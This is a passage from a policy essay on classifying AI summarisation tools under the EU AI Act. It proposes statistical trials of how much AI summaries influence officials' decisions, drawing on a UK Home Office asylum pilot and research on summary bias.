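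In an earlier version of the research, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 product reviews. Depending on the model, the summary's tone differed from the review's in about 15% to 35% of cases, usually by shifting between neutral and positive or negative. The tone reversed completely in only about 2% to 4% of cases. Summaries would change about one purchase in a hundred if only complete reversals had the 32-point effect, and 5 to 11 in a hundred if every change of tone had it. The models were small or are now outdated, and current ones probably distort less. But this means that two summarisers of the same type could fall on opposite sides of a 5-point margin because one works better than the other.

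Providers could not replace the trial with a survey of users. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 278 people, based on Amazon's review summaries. Participants preferred user reviews but often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them.

Summaries also change what people read. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, in which an AI summary raised purchase rates and led users to explore more hotels instead of reading detailed reviews. A similar effect on officials using the health fund's summariser would be a problem, because the exemption assumes that they go back to the medical reports.

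### A government pilot under the same rule

In a trial on real asylum cases, the British Home Office tested an AI tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) reports that officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results with and without the tool, and none of the officials interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions.

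The pilot was too small to pass the test, with 334 cases recorded with the tool and 95 without. If officials grant half of all claims, even identical grant rates in the two groups would leave an upper limit of nearly 10 percentage points on the difference. The evaluation states that the numbers were too small to test fully for differences in outcome, and it found no significant difference for the most common nationality.

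Technical specialists had also checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. An office that used the tool every day would presumably not do this, because checking would use up much of the time saved. The pilot therefore tested better summaries than officials might eventually get. The summaries did not indicate where in the transcript each fact came from, which made them harder to verify.

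### Classifying a system before anyone uses it

A threshold based on observed decisions is hard to reconcile with a law that has providers classify their systems by intended purpose before sale. For systems intended to sway voters, the draft calls the actual result after deployment "immaterial".

A provider could run the trial before the sale by having officials decide closed files again as an exercise. The Home Office's figures imply that reviewing a transcript takes about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. At those rates, reviewing the transcripts alone would take about 2,100 hours for the smallest trial in the table, somewhat more than one official's working year. Ruling out a 2-point rise would take about 13,000 hours. A ministry or a large supplier could manage the smaller trial, but a start-up probably could not.

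A live trial in the first offices to adopt the tool is much cheaper, since officials have to decide those cases anyway. The authority that buys the tool may also have its own reason to run one. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, reports a legal opinion that the Home Office may have to investigate how its tools affect asylum decisions before deploying them. The opinion relies on the Tameside duty, under which a British public body must take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides. If the opinion is right, some of the measurement would happen whatever the AI Act requires.

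Influence also varies with the user and the workload, so a pass in one office may not hold in another. Suppose a summary changes 1% of decisions in a quiet office and 8% in a busy one. A trial that drew half its files from each would show an average of 4.5%. With enough files, the tool would pass a 5-point margin even though it fails in the busy office. The margin should apply to each setting separately. A provider could state the highest workload at which it tested the tool and make this a condition of use, so that an office that gave its officials twice as many files could no longer rely on the result. The Commission already considers the context and conditions of use when it determines a system's purpose.

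### People whom an average hides

Even within one office, the average effect may be low while the effect on a few people is large. Binns and Veale (2021) raise this problem for Article 22 of the GDPR in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, arguing that human input may be adequate in general while decisions about some people remain effectively automated. Suppose officials read the original reports in 95% of files and the summary changes nothing there. In the other 5%, the reports are in a language the officials can't read, and the summary changes 60% of decisions, so it changes only 3% of decisions overall.

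Applying the test to each group separately would address this, but it requires many more files. If a group makes up 5% of files, a trial needs about 41,600 files to include 1,040 from that group on each side. Testing several groups also makes a harmless tool more likely to fail in at least one by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten groups, and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten. A looser margin for groups is a reasonable compromise. Ruling out a rise of 15 points takes only about 115 files from the group on each side, or 4,600 files in total if the group makes up 5% of files, and would still detect an effect of 60 points.

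Binns and Veale also discuss decisions made in several stages. In these, they note, it is unclear which stage contains "the decision", and an early automated step may rule out outcomes before a person is involved. In her Jotwell review of the article, Mireille Hildebrandt considers the law's focus on the final step perhaps the most significant of their points, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices that the last person faces. Counting cases from the tool's first action partly meets this objection, but each earlier outcome, such as a referral or a delay, might also need its own margin.

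They also ask whether an effect must actually occur or need only be possible, which the wording of recital 53 leaves open too. A trial with genuine outputs measures only the influence that occurs, so measuring possible influence would take a planted-error audit. In the Home Office pilot, 9% of summaries were flawed before the specialists removed them. If flawed summaries were left in at that rate and changed the decision in 30% of the affected cases, flaws alone would change 2.7% of all decisions. A complete test would set a limit for this figure too.

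Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic systems of this kind. A numerical threshold would give a clear result once someone had decided where the process starts and which groups to examine, but people could reasonably disagree about both, so the difficulty would remain.

### Good advice and tuned tests

Accurate advice should influence decisions. If a summary points out a diagnosis that officials often overlook, and 8% of claimants therefore receive care they were entitled to but would otherwise have been refused, a test that requires low influence would count this improvement against the tool.

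This flaw is less serious because failing triggers duties on accuracy, risk management and oversight rather than a ban, and those duties matter most when people act on the output. A preparatory tool can also be useful without changing any decisions, for example by saving an official 23 minutes. Still, the incentive is awkward, because the maker of an excellent tool may face heavier duties than the maker of one that officials ignore. Counting only harmful changes would avoid this, but researchers would then need to know the right decision in each case. They would also be testing the tool's quality, which is what the high-risk rules are for.

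Firms could also design the trial to get a low result, by exploiting the effects that Raji and Liu describe as sources of error in honest research. A provider could show the output in only a tenth of cases, lower the threshold for warnings until officials stop paying attention, or test an early version full of mistakes.

A provider could lower the measured effect even more simply by adding routine cases. If a tool changes 10% of decisions in disputed cases and none in routine ones, a sample with 80% routine cases yields an effect of 2%. The authority should therefore choose the offices and the mix of cases, and the provider should register the plan before the trial and test the version it sells. A substantial update would require a new trial. Drug testing uses similar precautions, but they would be expensive for software that changes every few weeks.

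### Choosing the margin

No formula determines whether the margin should be 2, 5 or 10 points. In a system that decides 100,000 claims a year, a tool just inside a 5-point margin could change nearly 5,000 of them. That may be tolerable for claims to a small allowance but unacceptable for asylum claims. The baseline also matters, because a 5-point rise doubles refusals if officials would otherwise refuse 5% of applicants.

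One possible benchmark is how often officials disagree with each other. If two officials who read the same files without AI disagree in 15% of cases, a claimant's result already depends considerably on which official decides the case, and a tool that changes 1% of decisions adds little to that variation. But the comparison is imperfect, because differences between officials may partly cancel out across an office, whereas one tool can push all the officials in the same direction.

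Choosing the margin is a value judgement, and a legislature or a publicly accountable authority should make it, not a provider's statistician. But this is a weak argument against using a number, because exempting all medical summaries is also a value judgement, and it accepts whatever influence they turn out to have. A stated margin at least lets the people affected argue about how much influence is too much.

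### Three ways to write the rule

Legislators could classify systems by output type alone, by measured influence alone, or by presuming a classification from the output type and allowing measurements to rebut it.

| | Type of output | Measured threshold | Rebuttable presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the provider knows the classification | Before sale | After a trial | Before sale, but it may change |
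| Effect of an inconclusive trial | None | The tool is high-risk | The presumption stands |
| Most likely mistake | Exempting an influential summary for good | Burdening harmless tools whose makers can't afford a trial | Exempting an influential summary until someone measures it |

The rule by type costs little to apply and is predictable, which matters to a small company deciding whether to build a product, but evidence about actual decisions cannot correct it. A pure threshold depends entirely on such evidence. Many trials would be inconclusive, as Dane County's would be with a 5-point margin, and most tools would have no trial at all. If every untested tool counted as high-risk, the exemption would be of little use to makers of translation and search software, which almost certainly changes few decisions.

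A rebuttable presumption seems the best of the three because it provides an answer even when the data are insufficient. It is also close to the draft's wording, under which a system that meets one of the four conditions "typically" does not materially influence the outcome. The word "typically" allows for exceptions, although the Commission provides no procedure for proving one.

The presumption should be easier for an authority to rebut than for a provider. An authority that suspects an exempt summariser of having a strong influence can study real decisions in offices that already use it, and would have to show that the lower confidence limit is above the margin. If the true rise is 10 points from a baseline of 70%, about 900 files per group are enough to show that it exceeds 5 points. A provider that wants an exemption for a recommending system has more reason and more opportunity to tune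 the trial, so it should have to pass in several offices that the authority selects, at full workload and with separate limits for the groups most at risk. The bar on profiling would apply whatever the result.

Either kind of trial needs software that can store its output for every file and hide it from a random group of officials. The Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, so they don't currently require the maker of an exempt summariser to build in either function. Legislators could make both functions a condition of the exemption, which would cost much less than requiring every provider to run a trial.
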